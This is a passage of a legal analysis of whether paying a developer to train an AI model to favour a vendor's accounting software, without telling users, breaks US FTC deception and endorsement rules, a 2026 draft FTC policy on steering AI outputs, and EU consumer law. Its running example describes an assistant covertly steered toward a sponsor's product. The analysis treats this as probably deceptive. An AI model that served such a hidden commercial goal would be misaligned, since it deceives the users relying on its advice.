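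Like the accounting vendor, the lenders bought a better position inside what looked like independent advice. LendEDU, however, had repeatedly said that payment played no part, and this false claim was central to the case. The order bars misrepresentation but lets the company sell rankings if it is honest about them. Because LendEDU settled, no court decided whether staying silent about the payments would have broken the law. The case is most useful against a developer that has made a similar claim. OpenAI, for example, describes ChatGPT's answers as "independent and unbiased", so it would be in much the same position as LendEDU if it sold a preference while still making that claim.

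### The FTC's posts on generative AI

FTC staff addressed chatbots directly in May 2023, in a post on the agency's business blog titled *The Luring Test*. Atleson, an attorney in the Division of Advertising Practices, warned that people tend to trust answers from machines that seem impartial, and that companies might exploit this "unearned human trust". The same division had written the search engine letters.

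According to the post, generative AI output should "distinguish clearly between what is organic and what is paid", which repeats the guidance on search. People should also know if an answer is steering them to a product "because of a commercial relationship". This second piece of advice describes the running example almost exactly, and it applies even without an advertisement. A further post, in June 2024, listed five things that companies should avoid with chatbots. *FTC Outlines Five Don'ts for AI Chatbots*, by Culp, Harned and Rovai, summarises the third as a warning against inserting ads into a chat without clarifying that they are paid content.

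The FTC removed both posts from its blog after the change of administration. In March 2025 the blog had no posts dated between December 21, 2020 and March 7, 2025, according to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*. More than 300 posts were gone. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that the agency took down more articles on AI later that year without explanation, whereas its previous leadership had put warning labels on older guidance it disagreed with. A reprint of *The Luring Test* is still available from New York University.

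The removal has little legal effect because the posts were nonbinding staff advice and Section 5 is unchanged. But a developer could fairly argue that the agency no longer visibly supports the clearest official statement about the developer's conduct. A court would probably give that statement little weight.

The FTC's current leadership is still interested in hidden bias. In February 2026 its chairman sent Apple a warning letter about unproven reports that the company favoured left-leaning sources when selecting news. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates February 9-13, 23-27, 2026* (2026) describes the chairman's three possible grounds for a violation: that the selection contradicts the platform's own terms of service, that it harms consumers in ways they cannot reasonably avoid, or that the failure to disclose political favouritism is a material omission. In July the FTC proposed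 a policy statement on undisclosed steering of AI outputs, which Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* discusses.

### The test applied to the running example

**The practice or omission must be likely to mislead.** Someone asks which accounting software would suit a small restaurant, and the assistant names the vendor's. The user will naturally assume the answer is based on the question and the model's information about the products. But the vendor paid the developer to train the assistant to name this product more often, and the developer has not disclosed this. Users are unlikely to realize it, since many people in experiments missed advertising that was present in the text. The FTC could challenge the arrangement as a whole and would not have to identify which 190 of 1,000 answers the payment changed.

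The staff's argument about what a reasonable consumer expects from search engines also fits AI assistants well. The large assistants label their advertising, and OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, so users have grounds to expect answers free of advertising. Assistants have a short history, but search engines had been a mass product for less than ten years in 2002. Users can know that an assistant has quirks and still assume that its preferences are not for sale. A developer could correctly point out that no model is impartial, since Parikh found strong brand preferences that nobody had bought, but early search rankings were imperfect too.

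**Materiality.** The FTC presumes that an omission is material when the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers would need the missing information to evaluate the product. The vendor's payment also suggests that it expected recommendations to affect sales. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, however, learning which books were sponsored made only a small difference to people's choices. Sponsorship could still be material when several products suit the user equally well, because the user then has little else to go on. A developer might argue that nobody is worse off in that case, but the test is whether the information is likely to affect the user's decision.

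All three elements are therefore plausibly present, though the second is the most open to dispute. This analysis assumes that the payment and its effect are known, but an investigator who had only the assistant's answers would not know either.

### Three defences

Arguing that every sentence in the answers is true would be the developer's weakest defence, because the deception test covers omissions and practices as well as statements. A disguised advertisement can be deceptive even if all its claims about the product are accurate. The chairman's theory about Apple likewise depends on undisclosed favouritism in choosing which articles people see, not on any article being false.

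A better argument is that the developer never promised neutrality. The developer could cite *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors whose fuel could spurt out and catch fire. The FTC held that a company does not deceive people by saying nothing about a subject when the circumstances give its silence no particular meaning. It did find the manufacturer's silence unfair, because the injuries were severe. The users in the running example suffer no comparable injury, so if the developer's silence also had no particular meaning, the FTC might have no case for either deception or unfairness.

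The reply is that a recommendation gives meaning to the silence about payment. The developer has spoken about accounting software, and a suggestion made in answer to a request for advice implies that the adviser chose it for the user's benefit. Commercial Alert argued similarly in 2001 that past practice had created an implied representation that search results were unpaid, a point that ClickZ's *The FTC and Disclosure, Part 1* discusses. The FTC's staff accepted the core of this reasoning when they based the expectation of relevance on industry practice. US rules on endorsements also reflect the idea that people give more weight to advice they think is independent.

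This reply depends on what users currently expect. If most assistants openly sold recommendations for some years, a reasonable consumer might stop assuming that their advice was unpaid, and failing to disclose payment would become less misleading. A single developer cannot achieve the same result with a line in its terms of service, because the staff's guidance calls for disclosures that are prominent and close to what they qualify.

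The third argument is that there is no advertisement to label. This is correct as a description of the product, and it does rule out some of the staff's advice:

| Guidance | Does it carry over to a preference in the weights? |
|---|---|
| Label paid results or set them apart (2002, 2013) | No, because nobody can identify the paid answers |
| Put the label near the result, or read it aloud (2013) | No, for the same reason |
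| Make clear that results depend partly on payment (2013 cover letter) | Yes |
| Explain paid inclusion and its impact (2002) | Yes, if the developer can measure the impact |
| Avoid misleading statements about how results arise (2002) | Yes, without any change |
| Do not make advertising look independent (2015) | Yes, if the answer counts as advertising |
| Tell people when a commercial relationship steers an answer (2023) | Yes for the assistant in general, no for a single answer |

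Section 5 prohibits misleading people, and labelling is a common way to avoid doing so, but being unable to label a paid preference is not a defence. The developer can still disclose the arrangement as a whole or turn down the money. The same applies when it supplies the model for another company's assistant. In 2002, FTC staff encouraged search engines that supplied paid results to other websites to discuss with those sites whether the results met the guidance. Unless the developer tells it, a company that rents a model has no obvious way to learn that a vendor paid for part of the model's training.

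## Is an assistant's recommendation an endorsement that must disclose who paid?

It probably is, at least if the company behind the assistant, rather than the model, counts as the endorser. The FTC's endorsement guidance covers people and organisations that promote a product for a seller, as well as the seller's own conduct. This gives the FTC a way to pursue the accounting vendor directly, which its letters to search engines did not.

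### What the Endorsement Guides require

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), known as the Endorsement Guides, interpret Section 5 but lack the force of law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception. They define an endorsement as an "advertising, marketing, or promotional message" that the audience will probably take to express the "opinions, beliefs, findings, or experiences" of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution".

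A material connection is a tie between an endorser and a seller that "might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement". The tie can be money, free products or another benefit, such as early access. It needs a clear disclosure if a "significant minority" of the audience does not understand or expect it.

Responsibility depends on a company's role:

| Role | In the running example | Possible grounds for liability |
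|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | The vendor | Misleading endorsements, or a connection that nobody disclosed |
| Endorser | The company offering the assistant | Claims it knows or should know are deceptive, or its own undisclosed connection |
| Intermediary | The developer, if another company offers the assistant | Helping to create or spread such endorsements |

The argument for applying the Guides to the running example has four premises: that the assistant's answer is an advertising message, that users take it to express the view of someone other than the vendor, that knowing about the payment would change how much weight they give the answer, and that they do not expect the payment.

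### Is the answer an advertising message?

An assistant's answer could be an endorsement even though no human wrote it, because the definition depends on what consumers are likely to believe and on who sponsored the message. Influencers often write their own sponsored posts. In one of the FTC's examples, a company pays a student to stream its video game, and the student endorses the game just by appearing to enjoy it.

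FTC staff explain in their answers to common questions that a message is an endorsement only if it is advertising "by or on behalf of a marketer". In the Guides' dog food example, a customer who buys a new brand and praises it online is not endorsing it. The same is true if the customer got the bag free with a coupon that went to every buyer of the older brand, and the manufacturer never asked for reviews. But a customer who joins a programme that provides free products in return for reviews is an endorser.

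The accounting vendor paid for recommendations, so it is most like the manufacturer in the review programme. The vendor that gives the developer 50,000 worked bookkeeping problems instead of money would be offering something like the coupon if it published the problems for anyone to use. If it gave them to this developer in the hope of recommendations, the vendor would resemble the manufacturer in another example, which sends a woodworking influencer an expensive lathe in the hope of a post. The influencer should disclose the gift if a significant minority of viewers are likely to be unaware of it.

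The FTC does not ask endorsers to separate the statements that a payment changed from those it did not. For example, its staff advise an influencer who is paid to post on Facebook and Instagram to disclose the deal in an extra, unpaid Snapchat post too, because the paid relationship still exists. This weakens an objection that a developer might make, that the assistant would have made more than half of these recommendations anyway.

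This solves much of the labelling problem, because a note that the vendor paid for part of the assistant's training would be accurate on every answer that recommends the vendor, whether or not the payment changed that answer.

### Whose opinion is it?

The FTC can largely avoid the question of whether a model has opinions, because its definition only requires an endorser to appear to be an individual, group or institution. When the FTC proposed this wording in 2022, it said the definition would cover virtual influencers, or "computer-generated fictional characters". One commenter called the wording ambiguous, but the FTC disagreed in its notice adopting the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), explaining that it also covers "non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements". According to the law firm InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers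 Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*, both the brand and the creators of a virtual influencer can be liable.

A virtual influencer usually looks like a person, though, whereas an assistant is openly software. A developer could argue that nobody mistakes it for an individual, group or institution, and that software has no opinions. The definition also covers "findings", which helps to answer the second point, since someone who thinks software has no opinions may still assume that it has compared the products.

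It is simpler to treat the deployer as the endorser, since the deployer is an institution and the answer appears in its product. The FTC takes this approach to a company whose website ranks wireless headphones, without having to decide whether the ranking formula has opinions. When a commenter asked what such a site had to do with endorsements, the FTC replied that the "review website is endorsing the products it is reviewing".

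In February 2026 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that a skincare company change or drop certain claims, including its app ratings, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends PrettyBoy Modify or Discontinue Certain Skincare Claims* (2026). The company had advertised a "100/100 Health Score" from Yuka, an app that scans and analyses product labels. Wolin and Desai (2026), in *No Substitute for Substance*, discuss the case as one about third-party endorsements and report that the company's evidence was insufficient. The comparison with the running example is imperfect because the skincare company repeated the app's score in its own advertising, while the accounting vendor does not repeat the assistant's recommendation.

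Under the Guides, an announcer in a commercial for a pain remedy is not an endorser, because viewers know the announcer only as the drug company's spokesperson. The same reasoning probably applies to OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, which users know they reached through an advertisement. Users of a general assistant have no such warning that its recommendations may be made on a seller's behalf.

The Guides also require endorsements to reflect the endorser's "honest opinions, findings, beliefs, or experience". This is hard to apply to a model because, unlike an influencer who praises one product while privately preferring another, a retrained model may have no other preference to conceal. The deployer may also have no view on accounting software. A regulator would do better to rely on the undisclosed payment than to argue that the recommendation was insincere.

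Claims of personal experience are easier to judge. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes an official at the National Advertising Division as saying that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". The assistant in the running example doesn't claim to have found the vendor's software easy to use, but an assistant that did would mislead people even if it disclosed the payment.

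### Would the payment matter, and do users expect it?

The test for a material connection is about credibility. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people found a chatbot less trustworthy when it labelled its advertising. This suggests that knowing about payment can affect how much weight users give an assistant's advice, even if it has little effect on what they choose. The experiment did not test a disclosure about training. The FTC also accepts that it must prove materiality in a Section 5 case and cannot shift that burden to the company.

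Whether users expect the payment depends on the setting. Under the Guides, a film star who praises a food's taste in a television commercial need not disclose the fee, because viewers expect stars to be paid. A doctor in a commercial for an anti-snoring product need not disclose an ordinary fee either, but should disclose being paid a share of sales.

Seeing a labelled ad below an assistant's answer doesn't tell a user that a vendor paid for the training behind the answer. A developer could argue that people now know assistants carry advertising, but the FTC answered a similar argument about video games in 2023. A commenter had said that many players know influencers get games early. The FTC replied that this general knowledge is different from knowing what a particular influencer received, which could be early access or a large payment.

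The FTC's staff also say that a website that reviews restaurants can sell them display ads without further disclosure if the ads are clearly recognisable as ads. But a review could be deceptive if buying an ad made it more favourable. The same reasoning would apply to an assistant trained to favour the companies that advertise beside its answers.

The developer's best analogy is product certification. In one example in the Guides, a paper company pays a non-profit association a reasonable fee to evaluate its product and then uses the association's seal. Consumers expect this kind of fee, so the company does not have to disclose it. A developer might rely on this example if it charged every accounting vendor the same fee for testing and trained the assistant on the honest results. In the running example, however, the vendor paid for a higher recommendation rate, regardless of what a test would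 have found.

### When disclosure is not enough

Disclosure might not make the arrangement lawful. In the headphone example, manufacturers pay the website for higher rankings. The FTC considers these rankings deceptive even if the site never claims to be objective or independent, an issue the LendEDU settlement left open. Disclosing that the site receives payments would be inadequate, because "the payments actually determine the headphones' relative rankings". A second version of the example covers a ranking method that favours sellers because of their relationships with the site. Paid fine-tuning is arguably such a method, with the favouritism in the model's weights instead of a formula.

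The headphone example is stricter than the FTC staff's advice to search engines, which allowed paid results with adequate disclosure, but the two may be compatible. Readers who are told that a website "receives payments" don't learn that the payments change the order, whereas a developer could disclose how much a payment raised the vendor's share of recommendations. The example does not settle whether that disclosure would be enough.

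The Guides' treatment of star ratings is closer to the statistical effect in the running example. Suppose a seller gives people a free product and $30 to write a review, positive or negative, and each review discloses the incentive. If these reviews materially raise the product's average rating, the average could still be deceptive, and the seller would probably have to provide a disclosure to people who see the average. The FTC does not need to show that any single review was too generous. By analogy, the Guides' treatment of ratings supports disclosing the effect on the assistant's overall recommendation rate.

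The requirements are stricter if the deployer presents the assistant as an accounting expert. An expert endorsement requires "an actual exercise of the expertise" in evaluating the product, and if it implies a comparison with other products, the expert must have made that comparison. The developer in the running example marked answers as better because they named the vendor, without evaluating its software, so disclosing the payment would not satisfy these requirements.

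### The 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials

The FTC also has a binding rule, the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect in October 2024 and bans practices such as selling fake reviews and buying positive ones. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations, but consumers cannot sue under the rule. It does not generally require influencers to disclose who pays them, and FTC staff say that only one of its sections covers endorsements by businesses or other entities.

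The FTC's section on *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (2024) applies when a business misrepresents, expressly or by implication, that something it "controls, owns, or operates provides independent reviews or opinions". The reviews must concern a category that includes the business or its own products. The section is not limited to websites. FTC staff give the example of a company that creates a fake seal of approval and awards it to its own products.

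The section probably does not cover the running example, because the vendor does not control the assistant and the developer does not sell accounting software. Paying for a training run gives the vendor influence over the answers, but not control of the company that provides them.

It could apply if the vendor launched its own "independent" bookkeeping assistant. It might also apply to self-preferencing, for example if a developer presented its assistant's advice on cloud services as independent while the assistant favoured the developer's own service. The developer could then face civil penalties even though no outsider had paid it, but this section would not cover a developer that sold the same preference to another company.

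### AI endorsers in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 consent order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews, according to Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update January 2026* (2026). The FTC has not abandoned its reviews rule, however. Its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), from the same month, gives recipients five business days to describe how they will comply. The Rytr decision is of limited help to the developer in the running example, because Rytr supplied a tool that its customers could use to write reviews, while the developer accepted money to change its own assistant's advice.

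States have focused on artificial people in advertising. Brands have begun to use AI-generated influencers on social media (PYMNTS, *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media*, 2026, citing a Guardian investigation). A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose certain "synthetic performers" (PYMNTS, *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law Raises Compliance Stakes for Advertisers*). California has adopted a similar requirement (Law360, *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'*).

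In August 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, issued voluntary rules on labelling AI in advertising. They cite a New York University study in which AI labels cut click-through by 31.5%, according to *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* (Rijo, 2026). Advertisers may have a commercial reason to avoid such labels. The state laws and the industry's rules concern the use of AI to make advertisements. Someone who asks an assistant about accounting software knows that the assistant is AI, but doesn't know that the vendor paid to influence its advice.

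### The vendor's own responsibility

Under the Guides, advertisers can be liable for "failing to disclose unexpected material connections between themselves and their endorsers". An advertiser can be liable even when the endorser is not. In one example, a drug company gives a dermatologist a study supporting its acne treatment but withholds a larger study that found no significant benefit. The dermatologist, who has no reason to suspect this, calls the treatment clinically proven. The company is liable for the claim, but the dermatologist is not.

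A deployer that rents a model without knowing about the vendor's payment is in a similar position to the dermatologist, except that it has no connection to the vendor to disclose. So the FTC would have to treat the developer as the endorser, or as an intermediary like an advertising agency or a review broker. The FTC does not regard companies that only provide production services as intermediaries, but a developer that prepared training examples to favour the vendor did much more than that.

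The FTC expects advertisers to tell their endorsers to disclose connections, check that they do, and act if they don't. The accounting vendor could require disclosure in its contract with the developer. Without access to the weights, it could then ask the assistant bookkeeping questions and check whether answers that recommend its product mention the payment. These steps would make enforcement less likely but would not rule it out.

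FTC staff say they usually focus on advertisers and their agencies in enforcement. An order can require a company to pay money that goes back to consumers. The FTC could also seek civil penalties from a vendor that engaged in deceptive endorsement practices after receiving a formal notice about them. A deployer might be able to say it knew nothing about the arrangement, but the vendor could not plausibly say so, because it signed the contract and paid for the training.

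## Is it deceptive to steer a model towards an undisclosed goal?

Steering a model towards an undisclosed goal would probably be deceptive under a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026, if users would not expect the goal. The draft is mainly about developers who train political or social aims into their models, but its reasoning also fits the running example. Critics have attacked the draft from several sides. Most of their criticisms are weaker in the running example, because the FTC can establish that a vendor paid for training without deciding which answers are true or neutral.

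### The FTC's reasoning

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies the ordinary deception test to AI in four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. A company that deliberately steers its system towards a goal users don't expect has therefore probably misled them.
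3. Honest errors are different. When a model makes something up because of its technical limits, no one has decided to put another goal ahead of the user's.
4. The company can avoid deceiving people by disclosing the other goal, but the disclosure must be prominent enough to correct what they would otherwise believe.

For the first step, the FTC relies on marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Anthropic described Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI called Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a figure that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking of what an AI system tells them.

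Steering a model can be deceptive whatever the company's motive. The FTC writes that a company might steer its system "for various reasons", including to comply with a state law, and could still deceive consumers.

Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough, and that the more a disclosure conflicts with what people reasonably expect, the more persistent and prominent it must be. In the running example, users have little reason to suspect that a vendor paid for the assistant's preferences, so the developer would probably have to tell them in the chat itself, and more than once.

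### An order about ideology

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that President Trump's December 2025 Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter a model's outputs to meet state law. When the FTC announced its draft policy statement, its chairman asked for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". One of the draft's main examples is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

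The other main target is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. The FTC argues that such a law could push developers to distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for discrimination, and that Section 5 overrides state law where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced the act in May 2026 with a version that takes effect in January 2027, but the FTC thinks the new version raises many of the same concerns. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), joined by 20 other attorneys general, replied that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law. This dispute hardly affects the running example, since no state law made the developer take the vendor's money.

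The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the draft, and comments closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, so any final version may differ. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* reports that the FTC released a separate statement that month on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects.

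Like the FTC's other policy statements, the draft would create no new legal duty even if the commissioners adopted it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that want the FTC to withdraw the draft, cite a case in which another agency treated a policy statement as law. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce its internet policy principles against Comcast, and in 2010 an appeals court threw out the order because the agency had not tied it to a duty in a statute. The FTC would be in a stronger position in the running example because it could bring its case under Section 5, whether or not the draft is adopted.

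### Does the reasoning cover a goal that somebody paid for?

The central language is broad enough to cover paid preferences. It applies to companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives", in a passage that the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, quotes and criticises. A sponsor's sales target is easily an unexpected objective. IAPP's *A View from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, says developers would have to disclose a "hidden agenda". But the examples in the FTC's announcement don't involve payment, and neither do those that PPC Land and the attorneys general discuss.

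A case about payment would be easier to bring than one about ideology. To show that a model's account of history is distorted, the FTC would need a view of what an undistorted account looks like. To show the paid preference in the running example, it would need the contract, evidence of the training and a record of what the company told users. The deception test is also mostly about effects on what people buy, and payment has an obvious bearing on that. Users who receive a slanted answer about history may object strongly but still make the same decisions about products.

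The running example is harder to fit under the FTC's draft, however, because the draft's title refers to the suppression of accuracy and the assistant has suppressed nothing accurate. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the draft as covering steering "away from a correct answer", but where several accounting products would suit a restaurant equally well, the vendor's product is a correct answer. The developer could say that the user received the best output possible, and that the payment only decided which of several equally good products the assistant recommended.

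The FTC would have to base its reply on the system's aim. It attributes to AI companies a promise that their systems *aim* for the best output, so a system that also aims to sell the vendor's product breaks that promise even when both aims lead to the same answer. The developer might respond that the FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives, such as brevity and clarity, and that users often expect this. But brevity and clarity help the user, while a tie-break in the vendor's favour helps only the vendor and the developer. A user who knew about the tie-break might look at the other products before choosing.

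The draft leaves other commercial cases less clear. Every developer trains its models partly to make money, for example by making them pleasant enough that people keep subscribing. Users presumably expect some of this, and the FTC concedes in a footnote that the exact line "may be difficult to draw". Payment from an outside company is a fairly clear place to draw it. Self-preferencing is a harder case, since some users may expect a company's assistant to favor the company's own products. A gift of training data from a vendor who asked for nothing is also harder.

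Old sponsored answers in the training data could also give a new model a preference that nobody planned. The FTC exempts hallucinations because they come from technical limits rather than a design decision, and a developer could claim the same exemption for an inherited preference. The attorneys general warn against making the exemption too broad, because developers may eventually be able to prevent hallucinations. The same argument applies to sponsored training data, because a developer who knows about the problem and does nothing has arguably made a design decision.

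### Which promises count?

The first step of the FTC's argument is the easiest to attack. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, thinks companies should disclose objectives users would not expect. But in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, he objects that the FTC has combined different companies' marketing into a single industry-wide promise. Much of that marketing consists of slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which the law treats as puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously.

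How much the FTC has to prove depends on the kind of promise:

| Kind of promise | Example | What the FTC would need |
|---|---|---|
| Express and checkable | "Ads do not influence the answers" | Proof that it is false; the FTC presumes that it matters to consumers |
| Implied | A recommendation reflects the user's needs, not a payment | Wording that clearly implies it, or evidence that people understand it that way; often proof that it matters |
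| Puffery | "Like an expert in your pocket" | Usually no case |

The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly been about promises in the first row. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Evolv for its claims about detecting weapons. Sayyed and the three advocacy groups all regard this as a proper use of Section 5.

OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers belongs in the first row too. If OpenAI sold a preference through a training contract, it probably could not defend itself by saying that the promise covered only labelled ads. The law-firm article *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* explains that the FTC looks at the "net impression" a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer. Most people would take OpenAI's promise to mean that advertisers cannot buy the answers. It would not help OpenAI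 that the promise was voluntary. The FTC has brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes, and it has challenged claims about following the advertising industry's own principles.

A developer that had made no such promise would be in a stronger position, because the FTC would have to rely on an implied promise or an omission. Sayyed cites a 1992 appeals court decision about Kraft's cheese advertising, under which the FTC can find an implied claim from the advertisement alone only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey. The International Center for Law & Economics examined the major AI providers' public statements and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable basis for enforcing the draft. But that conclusion concerns accuracy and ideology, and a provider's statements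 about advertising are usually much more specific than its statements about truth.

### There is no neutral model to compare with

The three advocacy groups argue that the FTC has misunderstood what a language model is. A model fresh from pre-training reproduces patterns in text, including false and biased text, and is of little practical use. To turn it into an assistant, developers must choose which answers to reward, so there is no "unaltered" version to return to. The attorneys general agree that models are never neutral, and add that correcting a bias in the training data can make a model more accurate. ACT, a trade association for app developers, says that users expect different things from a creative-writing tool than from an assistant for children.

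These are serious objections to a rule against ideological steering. If no model is neutral, anyone who accuses a model of bias has to compare it with somebody's idea of what it should output.

A paid preference is compared with the baseline, which is 22% in the running example. Nobody can say whether 22% is neutral. With five equally suitable products, one person might think 20% was fair, while another might want the assistant to recommend the cheapest every time. The FTC does not need to settle this, because its complaint would be that a payment changed the figure and users were not told. Measuring the size of the change is a separate problem.

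The objection is somewhat stronger if the payment had little effect. Suppose the vendor paid for the training and the assistant still recommended the vendor 22% of the time. The developer tried to steer the assistant but failed, whereas the FTC's draft is about companies that steer outputs. The rules on endorsements suit this case better because they concern the undisclosed tie as well as its effect.

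### What do users expect?

The three advocacy groups say the draft cites no survey or complaints data to show what people expect of AI systems. They add that the FTC's own examples suggest companies make different promises, with xAI selling Grok as unfiltered and Anthropic advertising Claude as safe, and that consumers can choose between them. Sayyed accepts that the 90% figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but denies that it shows what they believe about training. Someone may accept an answer without checking it and still expect the developer to have weighed accuracy against safety and tone.

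There is better evidence about payment, from the survey behind the FTC staff's 2002 letter and later research on chatbot advertising. None of it concerns preferences trained into a model, so the FTC would be wise to commission a survey that does, but the gap in evidence is much smaller than it is for ideological aims. Companies also compete by advertising different attitudes to safety or free expression, but not by advertising that their recommendations are for sale.

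Sayyed also reminds the FTC that it examines cases closely before acting when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because dissatisfied customers can leave. AI assistants often fit this description, and testers compare them constantly. But competition would do little to protect users from the accounting vendor's arrangement, because they cannot tell a purchased preference from the brand preferences that models acquire anyway. Sayyed accepts a similar point about unfairness, writing that the existence of alternatives is not enough if a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

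He suggests that the FTC collect evidence before finalising the draft, using its power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to demand reports from companies. It already used this power on chatbots in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to report on safety, data handling and how they make money, according to PPC Land. In a further order, the FTC could ask whether any outside company had paid for, or otherwise rewarded, changes to a model's training. No such sale has come to light, so the answers would also help establish whether any has happened.

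### Is training a form of protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court found that social media platforms engage in expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts. The Court wrote that it is not the government's job to "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression". The advocacy groups argue that choosing training data and rewarding certain answers is the same kind of editorial judgement. They say that if an agency ordered newspapers either to drop any undisclosed ideological aim or to print a disclaimer about it, nobody would mistake the order for consumer protection.

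*Moody* did not decide the status of AI training. Sayyed notes that Justice Barrett raised the question in her concurrence but left it open. The ACLU (2026) holds that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not.

The developer could still invoke *Moody*, since choosing which accounting software to recommend is a choice about content. But the newspaper comparison weakens that defence. A newspaper may publish any restaurant review it likes, yet the FTC could still object if the restaurant had secretly paid for the review and the paper presented it as independent, as it did to the disguised magazine advertisement. A rule against hidden payment also applies equally to every sponsor and every opinion, whereas the draft's examples all concern aims associated with the political left. Enforcing the payment rule only against disfavoured companies would raise the same constitutional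 problem, and the three groups think this risk is real. They contrast the administration's hostility to Anthropic with its failure to act against xAI after several incidents in which Grok's answers had apparently been steered.

Deception also has less constitutional protection than opinion. In March 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* again listed fraud among the few traditional categories of speech that the government can regulate based on content without automatically facing the strictest review. Not every Section 5 violation is fraud, because Section 5 doesn't require intent to deceive, but a developer that promised independent answers while secretly selling them would come close to fraud. Even the three advocacy groups accept that ordinary deception law may cover a company that secretly builds its product to do something other than what it tells customers.

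### What can the government make a developer disclose?

Requiring disclosure makes the developer say something, which raises a separate constitutional question. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed the government to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service. In *NIFLA* (2018), it refused to apply this lenient standard to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The notices did not concern the clinics' own services, and abortion is a controversial subject.

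Sayyed and the advocacy groups doubt that the FTC's draft would pass this test if it required a company to describe its own values as an ideology at odds with accuracy. A payment is easier to describe in neutral terms, but the wording still matters:

| Required statement | How it would probably fare |
|---|---|
| An accounting software company paid for part of this assistant's training. | Well: a fact about the service, and easy to check |
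| The payment raised that company's share of recommendations from 22% to 41%. | Less certain: it depends on how the developer measured the effect |
| This assistant puts its sponsor ahead of accuracy. | Badly: a judgement the developer can dispute |

The third statement might be false in the running example, since every answer is accurate. The second statement would tell users the most, but it is open to challenge. The advocacy groups hesitate to support compulsory benchmark results for now because researchers still disagree about whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. A developer could raise the same objection to a recommendation rate that changes with the choice of questions.

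The groups prefer disclosures of facts that already exist, such as the system prompt. Publishing the prompt requires no new statement from the developer, and 89% of participants in a study they cite supported some transparency of this kind. They argue that it would directly address the FTC's concern about steering, because system prompts steer models. But it would reveal nothing about the accounting vendor, which the prompt doesn't name. The groups also suggest standardised "model cards", which work like nutrition labels. A card that listed only technical facts could also miss the arrangement, unless the law required it to name anyone who had paid for the training.

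## What do EU and UK consumer law require?

EU and UK law both require businesses to make their commercial intent clear when it isn't apparent from the context, and a developer that secretly sold recommendations would probably break that rule. The EU also bans outright any undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. This ban would be easier to enforce because a regulator would not have to prove any effect on consumers, but it may not cover answers that an assistant gives without searching. The EU's newer laws on platforms and AI add little about payment.

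### The user must be a consumer

The main EU law is the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which bans unfair practices by businesses towards consumers. Directive 2019/2161 added rules on search results, which have applied since May 2022. A directive takes effect through national law, so each member state has its own version.

The directive defines a consumer as a person acting for purposes outside their trade, business or profession. This covers someone who wants to track household spending, but it excludes many of the people in the running example, such as a restaurant owner who wants accounting software for the restaurant. The distinction hardly matters in the United States, because the FTC also protects small businesses under Section 5.

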